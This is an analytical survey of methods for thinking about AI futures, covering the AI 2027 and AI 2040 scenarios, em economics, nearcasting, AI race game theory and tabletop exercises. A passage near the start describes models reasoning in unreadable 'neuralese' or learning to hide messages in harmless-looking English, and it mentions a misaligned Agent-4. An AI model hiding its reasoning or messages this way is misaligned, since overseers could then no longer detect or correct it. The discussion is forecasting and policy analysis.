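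The AI Futures Project later published its own alternative scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals start 3–9 months behind. By early 2026, several companies seemed to be competing closely for the lead, so the new scenario gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. Readers can compare the two stories to see what depends on one company being dominant.

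Arguments of this kind work best when readers know which details matter. In AI 2027, OpenBrain adopts a technique called neuralese in March 2027. Current models reason at length by writing words and reading them back, and each word or piece of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. With neuralese, a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which could carry over a thousand times more information, but people can't read them. AI 2027 says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be substantially more optimistic. Neuralese may never catch on, but the plot only requires that people lose the ability to read what the systems are thinking. AI 2027 suggests other ways this could happen, such as models learning to hide messages in harmless-looking English. It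 also specifies the location of China's largest data center, but that detail matters far less.

This is a good defense of writing such a story, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because most readers won't write a branch or claim a bounty. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the story has had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance. Lifland hoped a scenario would make the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does, and thought it had. Readers learn something if they come away thinking the story could happen, but those who conclude that it probably will may have made the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul.

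### When a story has too few surprises

Lifland pointed out an opposite danger. A writer who wants to stay plausible might choose the more likely course at every step. Suppose a drastic event, such as a war over Taiwan, has a 3% chance of starting in any given month. The writer leaves it out each month because it probably won't start then. But the chance that it starts at some point in 24 months is about 52% (1 − 0.97^24), so the writer has left out an event that was more likely than not to happen.

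The problem grows with the number of possible surprises. If ten unrelated events each have a 3% chance of happening in any month, the chance that none of them happens in two years is about 1 in 1,500. A story with none of them may still be more likely than any other single story, even though we should expect some of them to happen. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, even though we should expect about 40 tails.

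One remedy is to draw a random number from 1 to 100 for each event in each month and include the event if the number is 3 or less. The story then has a realistic number of surprises, but critics can mock it because each particular surprise was unlikely. Lifland thinks his team probably included too few surprises. Still, no single story can show how likely the war is. Leaving it out omits something more likely than not, but if the writer has it start in October 2026, there is only a 3% chance that a war will start that month. Someone therefore has to state the 52% chance of war within two years alongside the story, in a note or a separate forecast.

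### Testing a policy by writing its future

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, proposes using detailed stories to test policies. A policy's advocate tries to write a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, she asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, with every actor already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. Unlike scenario planning, scenario scrutiny is meant to find the weak points in a single plan.

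Writing a future in detail can show that some proposals have little content. A supporter of "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may discover that she has not decided who would vote on what. It can also show that a proposal rests on a bad analogy. Retraining workers, for example, is modeled on what governments did after earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs people retrain for and how long it takes AI to learn those too.

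A strategy with a clear goal may still leave out what happens after the goal is reached. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, offer China a license, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Someone who has no answer has not explained why winning would help.

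The question about equilibrium is useful for treaties, because a writer can easily forget that countries that were racing before they signed will look for ways to cheat. The authors found a related fault in their plans. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realized that a robust agreement would depend on technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it, and this changed what they thought governments should work on now.

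Their most contentious example is liability. Suppose Congress makes developers pay for harm that their AI systems cause. In September 2027, OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned, and DeepCent is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to sway executives who think the future of the world depends on who wins. The law may have prevented some reckless products earlier, but it doesn't help here. A supporter of liability can reply that she is more worried about criminals misusing AI, and that courts could still make the company pay after that kind of harm. The authors accept this reply and see it as progress, because the two sides now know that they disagree about which future is likely. They would still ask her how much she had to change her own expectations to find a story in which the law made a difference.

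One reader of the proposal objected that governments often act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. If so, a story in which every state follows its interests will be wrong. The proposal does allow for actors who behave against their interests, as long as the writer explains why. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone predict when a government will act on a whim.

The paper treats a plausible story in which a policy works as a minimum requirement, not as proof that the policy is good. The story is like the blueprint a builder must submit with a bid, which isn't enough to win the contract. Even as a minimum requirement it is imperfect, because an inventive writer may make a poor policy appear to work, and an unimaginative one may fail to see how a good policy could succeed. The paper also warns that a story doesn't show which parts its writer is sure of, since a narrator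 can hardly write that "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". It recommends policies that would also work in many other futures, so a set of scenarios is still needed.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Lifland and his colleagues had failed to write a realistic long slowdown for *AI 2027*, so they tried again in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. This time they wrote a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040. The writers think this is plausible enough to aim for, but they don't predict it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen said the purpose was to spread over many years, perhaps a decade, the change that the world is on course to go through in a single year.

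Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal, an old and simple idea worked out in unusual detail. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing power, and the whole world pauses training new models. Inspectors would probably check that data centers only run existing models. After long negotiations, companies in several countries slowly resume development under joint rules. They publish their research to prevent companies from hiding dangerous discoveries and governments from secretly training models to be loyal to them.

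The authors also considered a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S. They rejected it because they expect any such pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps into a race under worse conditions, and because the longer it lasts, the more likely someone is to build superintelligence in secret.

Plan A is slow compared with what the authors expect without it, but it would still bring enormous change. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

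Critics have concentrated on the people who would have to carry the plan out. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises how Plan A deals with cheating. Each side keeps its newest computers on territory that the other can reach, so a country that breaks the deal would lose the advantage it hoped to gain. Plan A even explains why a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam would probably fail. But inspectors only produce evidence. If a data center's records don't add up, someone must decide whether this is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project, and that person may have strong reasons to prefer one answer. Better sensors would not remove this problem, although a treaty could specify in advance who decides and how quickly.

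A reader of the announcement made a more basic criticism. He thinks the story requires American politicians to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy, and he doubts that a typical presidential candidate sees either point. He also asks why a government that feared AI companies would not take them over, when it has the legal means and voters dislike the companies. This is a serious question by the authors' own test. The arrangement of the computers gives both governments a reason to stay in the deal once it exists, but it doesn't explain why they would sign it or why private companies would still be in charge when they did.

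Other readers doubt the plan's usefulness. In a forum thread on *AI 2040*, one commenter thought the piece too strange to persuade politicians. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished it had paid more attention to a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. In that world, governments would have disrupted an industry to slow progress that was already slow. Plan A could still have been a sensible precaution, just as insurance can be worth buying even if there is no fire, but the case for it depends on how likely a fast takeoff is.

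The low probability that many details are all right matters more for a plan than for a prediction. If *AI 2027* has the wrong month for a theft, most of the story could still be right, but Plan A fails if any essential step fails. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two governments sign, a 70% chance that inspection then works, and a 70% chance that ten years is enough to solve alignment. The plan would succeed about 10% of the time. It could still be the best choice if every alternative does worse. Plan A is presented as "the least bad plan we currently know of", so critics who favor a permanent pause could usefully write their own version of the 2030s in the same detail, including an attempt to cheat.

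## Speculating within fixed rules

*AI 2027* could include anything its writers found plausible. Novelists have even more freedom, but they don't use it mainly to predict the future. Avin points out that they have to entertain, tend to give AI a robot body because audiences can picture one, and face little accountability for misleading anyone. Writers of structured speculation give up some of this freedom by fixing their assumptions in advance.

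### Cheap copies and low wages

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, the economist who had objected to Vinge's word "unknowable", describes a whole society with one new technology, the brain emulation, or "em". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Engineers scan the brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, the em thinks, talks and works like the original person. Hanson assumes that people can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. He relies on standard physics, economics and other established science for everything else.

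Physics, for example, limits how far apart ems can work. Suppose a person reacts in about a tenth of a second. An em running a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, during which light travels 30 kilometers. A signal has to go out and come back, so two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within 15 kilometers of each other. Close colleagues at that speed therefore need to run on computers in the same city, however good their virtual reality is.

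Hanson's best-known conclusion, that wages fall almost to subsistence, comes from economics. An em is a computer file, so the number of workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers. Suppose an em accountant costs $2 an hour to run and accountants earn $30. Someone can start another copy and offer its work for $29, and someone else can then offer $28. Making copies stays profitable until the wage falls to about the cost of one more copy. Hanson told Gizmodo that this cost includes the hardware, a share of the training, and whatever extra is needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The share of training is tiny because many copies split it. If training one accountant costs $1 million and employers make 10,000 copies, each copy's share is $100.

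By the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, or at most about $8 an hour in this example. Humans can't compete at that wage because they need food and housing. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) predicts that most humans will be forced to retire but will live comfortably on investments in the em economy. People without investments would not have this income.

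By the same reasoning, Hanson thinks slavery would be possible among ems but not very profitable, a conclusion few novelists would have chosen. A slave owner profits from the difference between what a worker produces and what it costs to keep the worker alive. If free ems already earn little more than it costs to run them, an owner would gain little by enslaving them.

Hanson bases many of the book's other details on analogies with people. He says ems tend to be married, religious and early risers because productive people are. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, and would probably choose humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson does allow for selection. He expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, and most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. But the stricter the selection,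 the less we can infer about ems from ordinary humans. Caplan's objection doesn't weaken Hanson's argument about wages, since uncomplaining workers would accept low pay even more readily.

The wage argument depends on free copying. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly because simple assumptions make further analysis easier. His conclusion might not hold if governments limited copies or set a minimum wage, though a country that did so alone might lose work to its neighbors. Hanson thinks a worldwide limit would require surveillance that would be hard to manage. His argument also requires machines to be cheap, near-perfect substitutes for workers, a premise Caplan identified in an earlier exchange with him on Econlib. If customers insisted on human nurses, nurses' wages could rise while accountants' wages collapsed.

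Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived, which now looks unlikely. Language models outperform experts with doctorates on difficult science questions, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument could still hold, because a language model is also a file that people can copy, but his predictions about ems' marriages and religion probably would not.

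### A future much like the present

While trying to decide which AI projects deserved grants, Holden Karnofsky found that many actions that would help under one theory of the future would do harm under another. For example, helping a careful company get ahead is useful if its rivals are reckless, but harmful if it speeds up a race that would otherwise have stayed slow. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), he proposed answering such questions by assuming that the key events happen in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. He named the method after nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election if people voted today.

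His own nearcast is about Magma, an imaginary AI company whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems largely by having people approve or disapprove of what they do, and nobody can see much of what happens inside them. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without expecting a less careful competitor to deploy a similar system first.

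With these facts fixed, the vague question of how to make AI go well becomes the more manageable one of how Magma should use the delay. People approve of what looks good to them, so training could reward a system for seeming honest when it isn't. Magma can't tell whether a system is honest by looking inside it, so it needs another way to tell and has between six months and two years to find it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the delay. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a company with OpenBrain's lead would no longer be the one deciding if it paused for a year. The conclusion also depends on similarity to today. If transformative AI takes another thirty years, companies may train it in an entirely different way, and advice about human approval could be useless.

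Karnofsky assumes that a world like ours is a year away from transformative AI, and points out that such a world would be about to change extremely fast, faster than he expects. He keeps the assumption partly because a short, dramatic period is easier to imagine, and partly because people in that world would have the least time to think, so thinking beforehand would help the most. The second reason is a good one, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff more likely. A grantmaker still has to weigh the value of being ready for one against the chance that it happens.

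One reader disliked the name because nearcasts lack the track record that made people trust election and weather nowcasts. Karnofsky claims only a weak form of feedback, in which people who repeat the exercise every few years can see how their conclusions change as the world does. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, and he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that AI safety, once mostly theory with little feedback, now offers plenty of concrete work. If he is right, researchers can now test some of what they could only imagine in 2022.

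### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925–2025 arrived within ten years of 1925. In this scenario, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the real settlement, thought the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

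Speeding up technology is dangerous if people still think, talk and learn at their usual pace. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century with normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The comparison helps identify the institutions that would struggle. Those with fixed schedules are the most obvious. A president would see what is now forty years of technological change in a four-year term. Institutions that learn from their mistakes over decades would also have trouble. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If diplomats had worked at the same pace while technology advanced ten times as fast, 230 years' worth of inventions would have appeared before the treaty opened.

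MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that something like this is likely. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows 25-fold a year, because running them becomes about 10 times more efficient and available computing power grows 2.5-fold. If these trends continue until AI does as much research as humans do, then a year later AI would do 25 times as much, and total research effort would have grown about 13-fold.

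The conclusion depends on the trends lasting at least that long, and on extra thinking producing extra technology. Limits on power, chip production or data could end the trends early. Slow experiments could prevent extra thinking from producing extra technology, because adding AI systems can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development. If most important inventions turn out to need slow experiments, a century of progress won't happen in a decade.

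The warning about institutions would still apply if the speedup were smaller. If technology advanced only three times as fast as now, a four-year presidency would span twelve years of change at today's pace. The two authors acknowledge that better AI advisers could help leaders keep up. Governments could go further and let AI systems make the decisions, which would remove the delay but leave people with less control over the outcome.

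### Experiments on people in imagined futures

Hanson, Karnofsky, MacAskill and Moorhouse all had to guess how people would behave. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose putting people into simulations of a future technology and measuring what they do. The method is meant to address the dilemma, described by the writer David Collingridge, that a technology is easiest to steer when we know least about its effects.

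Their best-known experiments concern driverless cars. Starting in 2016, they described unavoidable accidents in which a car had to choose whom to spare. They assigned participants to different hypothetical regulations, then recorded whether people would support the government that imposed them and whether they would buy the car. As citizens, people wanted cars that saved as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that put passengers first. A rule requiring cars to minimize deaths could therefore lead to more deaths if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers and the rule discourages people from buying them.

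The team later built the Moral Machine, which showed such dilemmas as pictures and collected more than 40 million decisions from people around the world. Each dilemma varied several factors at once, so the researchers could work out how people traded one against another. In one experiment by other scientists, people took orders from a robot boss instead of looking at pictures, and they tended to obey it. The robot moved its neck and blinked by itself, while hidden experimenters chose what it said.

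Such experiments are useful only if people in a simulation behave as real users eventually will. Rahwan and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. People are poor at predicting their own feelings. Society may change before the technology arrives, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made care robots more acceptable. The technology may also develop differently than expected. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction. The finding about driverless cars could also prove wrong if customers offered a real choice bought the car that saved the most lives. Passengers in San Francisco's driverless taxis don't get that choice, so their behavior can't test the finding.

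For these reasons the researchers prefer limited technologies to ones that would transform civilization. One example they give is a novel by Ada Palmer in which free, supersonic flying cars bring about the end of nation states. A participant would have to imagine both the car and a world without nations. The collapse would also take years or generations, much longer than an experiment that might last an afternoon. They suggest studying the short-term effects of technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, and dividing AI into narrower uses, such as a system that decides which patients to treat first.

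### Sliding from "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had raised a more basic objection to speculation long before. In *If and Then* (2007), he complained that ethicists writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement would begin with a remote possibility and then treat it as a fact that demanded action. Suppose someone says that if we could conquer aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. This conditional is reasonable, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research is complicit in murder. That claim leaves out the "if", although nobody has shown that a cure is possible.

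Nordmann thought extrapolation made it easier to treat a speculative technology as if it were on its way. In 2002, paralyzed patients could use brain implants to send 2 bits of information a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, such patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out letters by concentrating to transmitting thoughts. He also considered attention scarce, and worried that ethicists who debated mind-reading machines had less of it for brain implants that were already changing patients' moods. He contrasted such speculation with the response to global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then asked what could be done about it.

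One of Nordmann's targets was Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could turn out to be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this argument to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists can't absolutely prove evolution. The comparison is unfair because Bostrom asked people to consider a possibility, which requires much less evidence than teaching something as science. Nordmann also called human-level AI "incredible", and nineteen years later that judgment looks worse than Bostrom's.

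The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative questions, science would advance without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical work would never be done. She thought the issue of speculation was a distraction, and that people should focus on whatever would do the most good. Sometimes this means preparing for something unlikely, as when a town builds a wall against a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year.

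Roache is right that a low probability isn't enough reason to ignore a danger. But the town can take its 1% from flood records, and nobody has such records for ems. Without them, someone who wants funding can imagine a larger disaster whenever critics lower the probability. So her reply makes Nordmann's demand for evidence more important, even though it defeats his suggestion that ethicists should limit themselves to the present. Nordmann and Arie Rip later asked for a "reality check" before ethical debate begins, according to *From Nano to Quantum*. That request is easier to accept, as long as a possibility can pass the check without being probable.

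### Where the objection applies

Nordmann made an exception for thought experiments. Philosophers can learn from an evil demon without believing in one, and most of *The Age of Em* can be read in the same way. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that idealized technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. Hanson does make practical recommendations. He advises readers to hold assets that don't depend on wages, which is sensible if any cheap machine might take their jobs. But he also recommends faster progress in modeling brain cells. As preparation for an em economy, this makes sense only if ems are reasonably likely, and describing their cities in detail doesn't make them more likely.

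Nearcasting is more exposed to the risk that readers take claims about a scenario as claims about the real world, because Karnofsky uses it to decide what to do now. He writes "the alignment problem is difficult" when he means that it is difficult in his scenario. He warns readers about this at the start, but someone who reads only the recommendations could easily miss it. A grantmaker can guard against this mistake by asking whether each project would still be worth funding if Magma had no time to spare, or if transformative AI were decades away.

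MacAskill and Moorhouse also want action now, but they do much of what Nordmann asked by presenting evidence for their "if". His complaint about extrapolation still partly applies, because past growth in computing power doesn't prove that AI will match human researchers. Their proposals need different amounts of evidence. Better AI tools for government decisions would be useful even if progress slowed, while rules for owning resources in space can probably wait unless an intelligence explosion is coming.

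The objection applies to the old surveys about improving minds with nanotechnology, but hardly at all to experiments on technologies that already have prototypes. Researchers who keep to prototypes can't use the method on superintelligence directly, but they could still test parts of the other arguments. For instance, they could give officials a simulated missile crisis, randomly allow them either twenty minutes or a full day to respond, and provide half of each group with an AI adviser. The results would show whether the adviser made up for the shorter deadline, at least for today's officials and AI.

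## Game theory and role-play for reasoning about rivals

How long Magma can delay and whether OpenBrain can risk a pause depend on what their competitors do, and those competitors are trying to guess what Magma and OpenBrain will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. An analyst using it states what each side wants and calculates its best move. In a role-play, people take the parts of the rivals and act out the situation.

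### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

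A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its hostility toward that rival. At a hostility of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, the most capable possible team leads the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain by abandoning safety entirely. If µ is close to 0, all teams are about equally capable and differ only in how much they cut corners.

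The model assumes that teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams have a hostility of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins about 55% of the time, but its AI works only 90% of the time, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.49. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

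If µ is 1 instead, the same cut raises the chance of winning to about 60% and the expected payoff to 0.54. The rival then cuts too, and both keep cutting until safety has fallen to 0.5, which means half of such races end in disaster.

If µ is again 2 and each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium a team with a capability of 1 wins with probability 1 − s, where s is its safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its expected payoff is s(1 − s), which is highest when s is 0.5. By the same reasoning, every team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and an average safety level of 2/3, so the risk of disaster is 33%.

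Finally, suppose both teams' capabilities, 1.5 and 1.1, are public. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.7, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3 instead of the zero it would get by losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. Its rival could then win only by giving up all safety, which would gain it nothing. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

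The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | µ | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

### Why more information can raise the risk

When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each team in the first row has an even chance of winning safely, and cutting corners would put that chance at risk. Once teams know their own capabilities, a weak team knows it will almost certainly lose a safe race, so it has little to lose by cutting corners. Once everyone's capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Teams that learn they are far ahead don't offset this added risk, because they were already taking every precaution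 and can't become safer.

The last row is an exception, because when hostility is low and skill matters little, making everything public is safer than having each team know only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing more information then, and keeping it secret when hostility or the importance of skill is higher. They also suggest merging teams. In the first row, adding three more teams would raise the risk from 0% to 60% even if nobody knew anything.

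The result about information applies only to what teams know about one another's capabilities. It doesn't cover inspections of their precautions, since the model has no agreements for inspectors to enforce. Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, countries would declare their computing power, which is information about capability, but they would do so as part of a deal to stop racing. The three authors also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that such a deal needs.

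The safest case, in which teams don't know their own capabilities, seemed realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. It is much less realistic now that companies constantly test their models and publish many of the scores. But rivals still don't see everything, since a company may use its best model privately for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to this situation by modeling a race in which a company's internal capabilities become visible to others, and start to generate profits and risk, only after a delay.

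### Letting the racers wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lets developers choose when to deploy, whereas the teams in the 2013 model can't postpone anything. The longer a developer waits, the more it learns about safety, with diminishing returns. The probability that its AI is safe after τ years is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, the probability is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 86% after four.

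The two rivals in this model deploy too early, and a worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. To see how this can happen, suppose a company is convinced that its rival will deploy tomorrow, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. If the company deploys an equally risky system today, the chance is still 30%. Doubling the damage makes both options worse by the same amount, so the company's choice depends only on who gets the prize. The size of the damage would matter if the company thought its rival might wait.

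The paper acknowledges that its two rivals are identical and learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whereas a real race may include many companies and smaller states. It also describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which rivals have different beliefs about safety. A company that thinks it is more careful than its competitor can persuade itself that deploying early serves humanity.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can choose to pause, and calculates how high certain costs must be before pausing serves their own interests. It also describes a dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather pause if the other does too, so each mainly needs confidence that the other will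 pause.

In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether safe or unsafe development earns a company more points can depend on a single number, the chance that an unsafe company avoids a disaster. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and the one that makes more progress overall wins a prize. If both are always safe, each expects 59 points. If one is always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe company expects 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster, while the safe one expects 5.4. If both are always unsafe, each expects 68 points multiplied by that chance.

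At a 30% risk of disaster, a company facing a safe rival expects 85 points from being unsafe and 59 from being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 48 from being unsafe and 5.4 from being safe, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70% risk, being unsafe against a safe rival brings only 36 points, so two safe companies would have no reason to change, but a company would still be unsafe if it expected its rival to be. This game is a trust dilemma, and it applies at risks between about 52% and 92%. Above that range, being safe is better whatever the rival does. Two governments could therefore disagree about which game they are in only because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

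The experiment's main finding was that players who fall behind develop unsafely. This fits the weak team in the 2013 model, which gambles because it expects to lose. But in both, the players can only choose how safe to be. They can't threaten each other, offer a deal or misread a message, and those things often decide real conflicts.

### A session of Intelligence Rising

People in a role-play can do all of these. In his survey of ways to explore AI futures, Avin concluded that role-plays and similar exercises were perhaps the most promising, provided they were realistic and based on data. That conclusion led to Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise (a moderated game in which people play the actors in a scenario and choose their moves). It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules in 2019.

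Players form teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Every team is trying to develop radically transformative AI. Each turn, the teams choose policies and other actions and put resources into research. They can't jump straight to the most powerful systems, because a technology tree sets out which advances depend on which others.

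Facilitators decide what happens when the rules don't settle it. Suppose the Chinese team tries to steal a model from Microsoft. A facilitator judges how well Microsoft has protected it and how likely the theft is to succeed, and may then roll dice for the result. If the theft succeeds, the facilitator also decides whether Microsoft notices. Players can argue with these decisions, but the game has to continue.

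The three lead facilitators have published lessons from 43 games totaling almost 200 hours. Races between the teams tended to destabilize the game world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its lead through theft. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

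These lessons are the impressions of people who designed and ran the games. They help planners find problems they have overlooked, such as what happens to a treaty when one signatory suspects a theft. They are weaker evidence of how often such problems would arise in reality, because a facilitator who believes that cybersecurity matters will probably make it matter in her rulings.

### The exercise behind AI 2027

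The AI Futures Project designed a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8–14 people and has run it more than 30 times. The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The designers chose this date because it was the last point at which their story still felt anything like a robust prediction. They expected major governments to consider extreme moves after that, and no one can use trends in computing power to predict whether a president will nationalize a company.

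*AI 2027* benefited most from the role-play exercise where extrapolation was least useful. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff and journalists, so the games show how people with some relevant experience react to the situation. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. In some games the governments hardly react, and the leading company ends up with the power.

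One player in an AI crisis simulation has to play the AI, a part Steven Adler describes taking in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. Each round lasted half an hour and represented a few months, and his character grew more capable as the game went on. He pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. He can announce that the AI has found a flaw in every bank's software, but he can't come up with a strategy that no human would think of. The exercise is therefore better for exploring how governments react to a powerful AI than what the AI would do.

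The players' temperament matters too. After one game, a participant thought the China team could have been bolder and pushed harder for an early deal, and he wanted to replay it to see whether China could win that way. In another version he had played, the American government started out much more worried and competent than he expected the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause. Players can learn about running a pause from a game with that starting point, but not whether a government would want one.

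### What a few dozen games can show

Thirty games are too few to estimate the probability of a rare outcome. Even if each game were an independent sample of the real future and three ended in a world war, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The games are not independent, because they share designers, a starting point and often a social circle. Another thousand games would narrow the range but would not remove any bias they all share.

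People who volunteer to simulate an AI crisis probably worry about AI more than the average government minister does. They may also take more risks in a game than in a real crisis, because nobody dies and war is more exciting to play than a long negotiation. Organizers could test whether the choice of players affects the results by giving the same scenario to groups of worried researchers, skeptical officials and people with no interest in AI. If the groups behaved alike, it would matter less who volunteers.

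### Green's test on real conflicts

Researchers can compare role-plays of ordinary disputes with what actually happened, which is not possible for games about superintelligence. Contact Energy, an electricity company in New Zealand, once had its executives act out how competitors would behave in a reorganized market. The result was so different from what the executives believed that they ignored it. A manager later said that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened and that game theory had been no help.

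*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared unaided judgment, game theory and role-play as ways to forecast decisions in six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognize. Everyone received a description of a conflict and a list of possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, judged which decision was most likely. Game theorists did the same, knowing that Green was testing game theory. Other participants, also mostly students, acted out the conflict, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

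In the nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They had to stay in character but could otherwise improvise. If the two sides had not agreed after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help, as the law at the time required. Of the 22 groups, 18 reached the same settlement as the real negotiators.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
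|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek money from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a new way to distribute its products | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company decides what to do about one of its drugs | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
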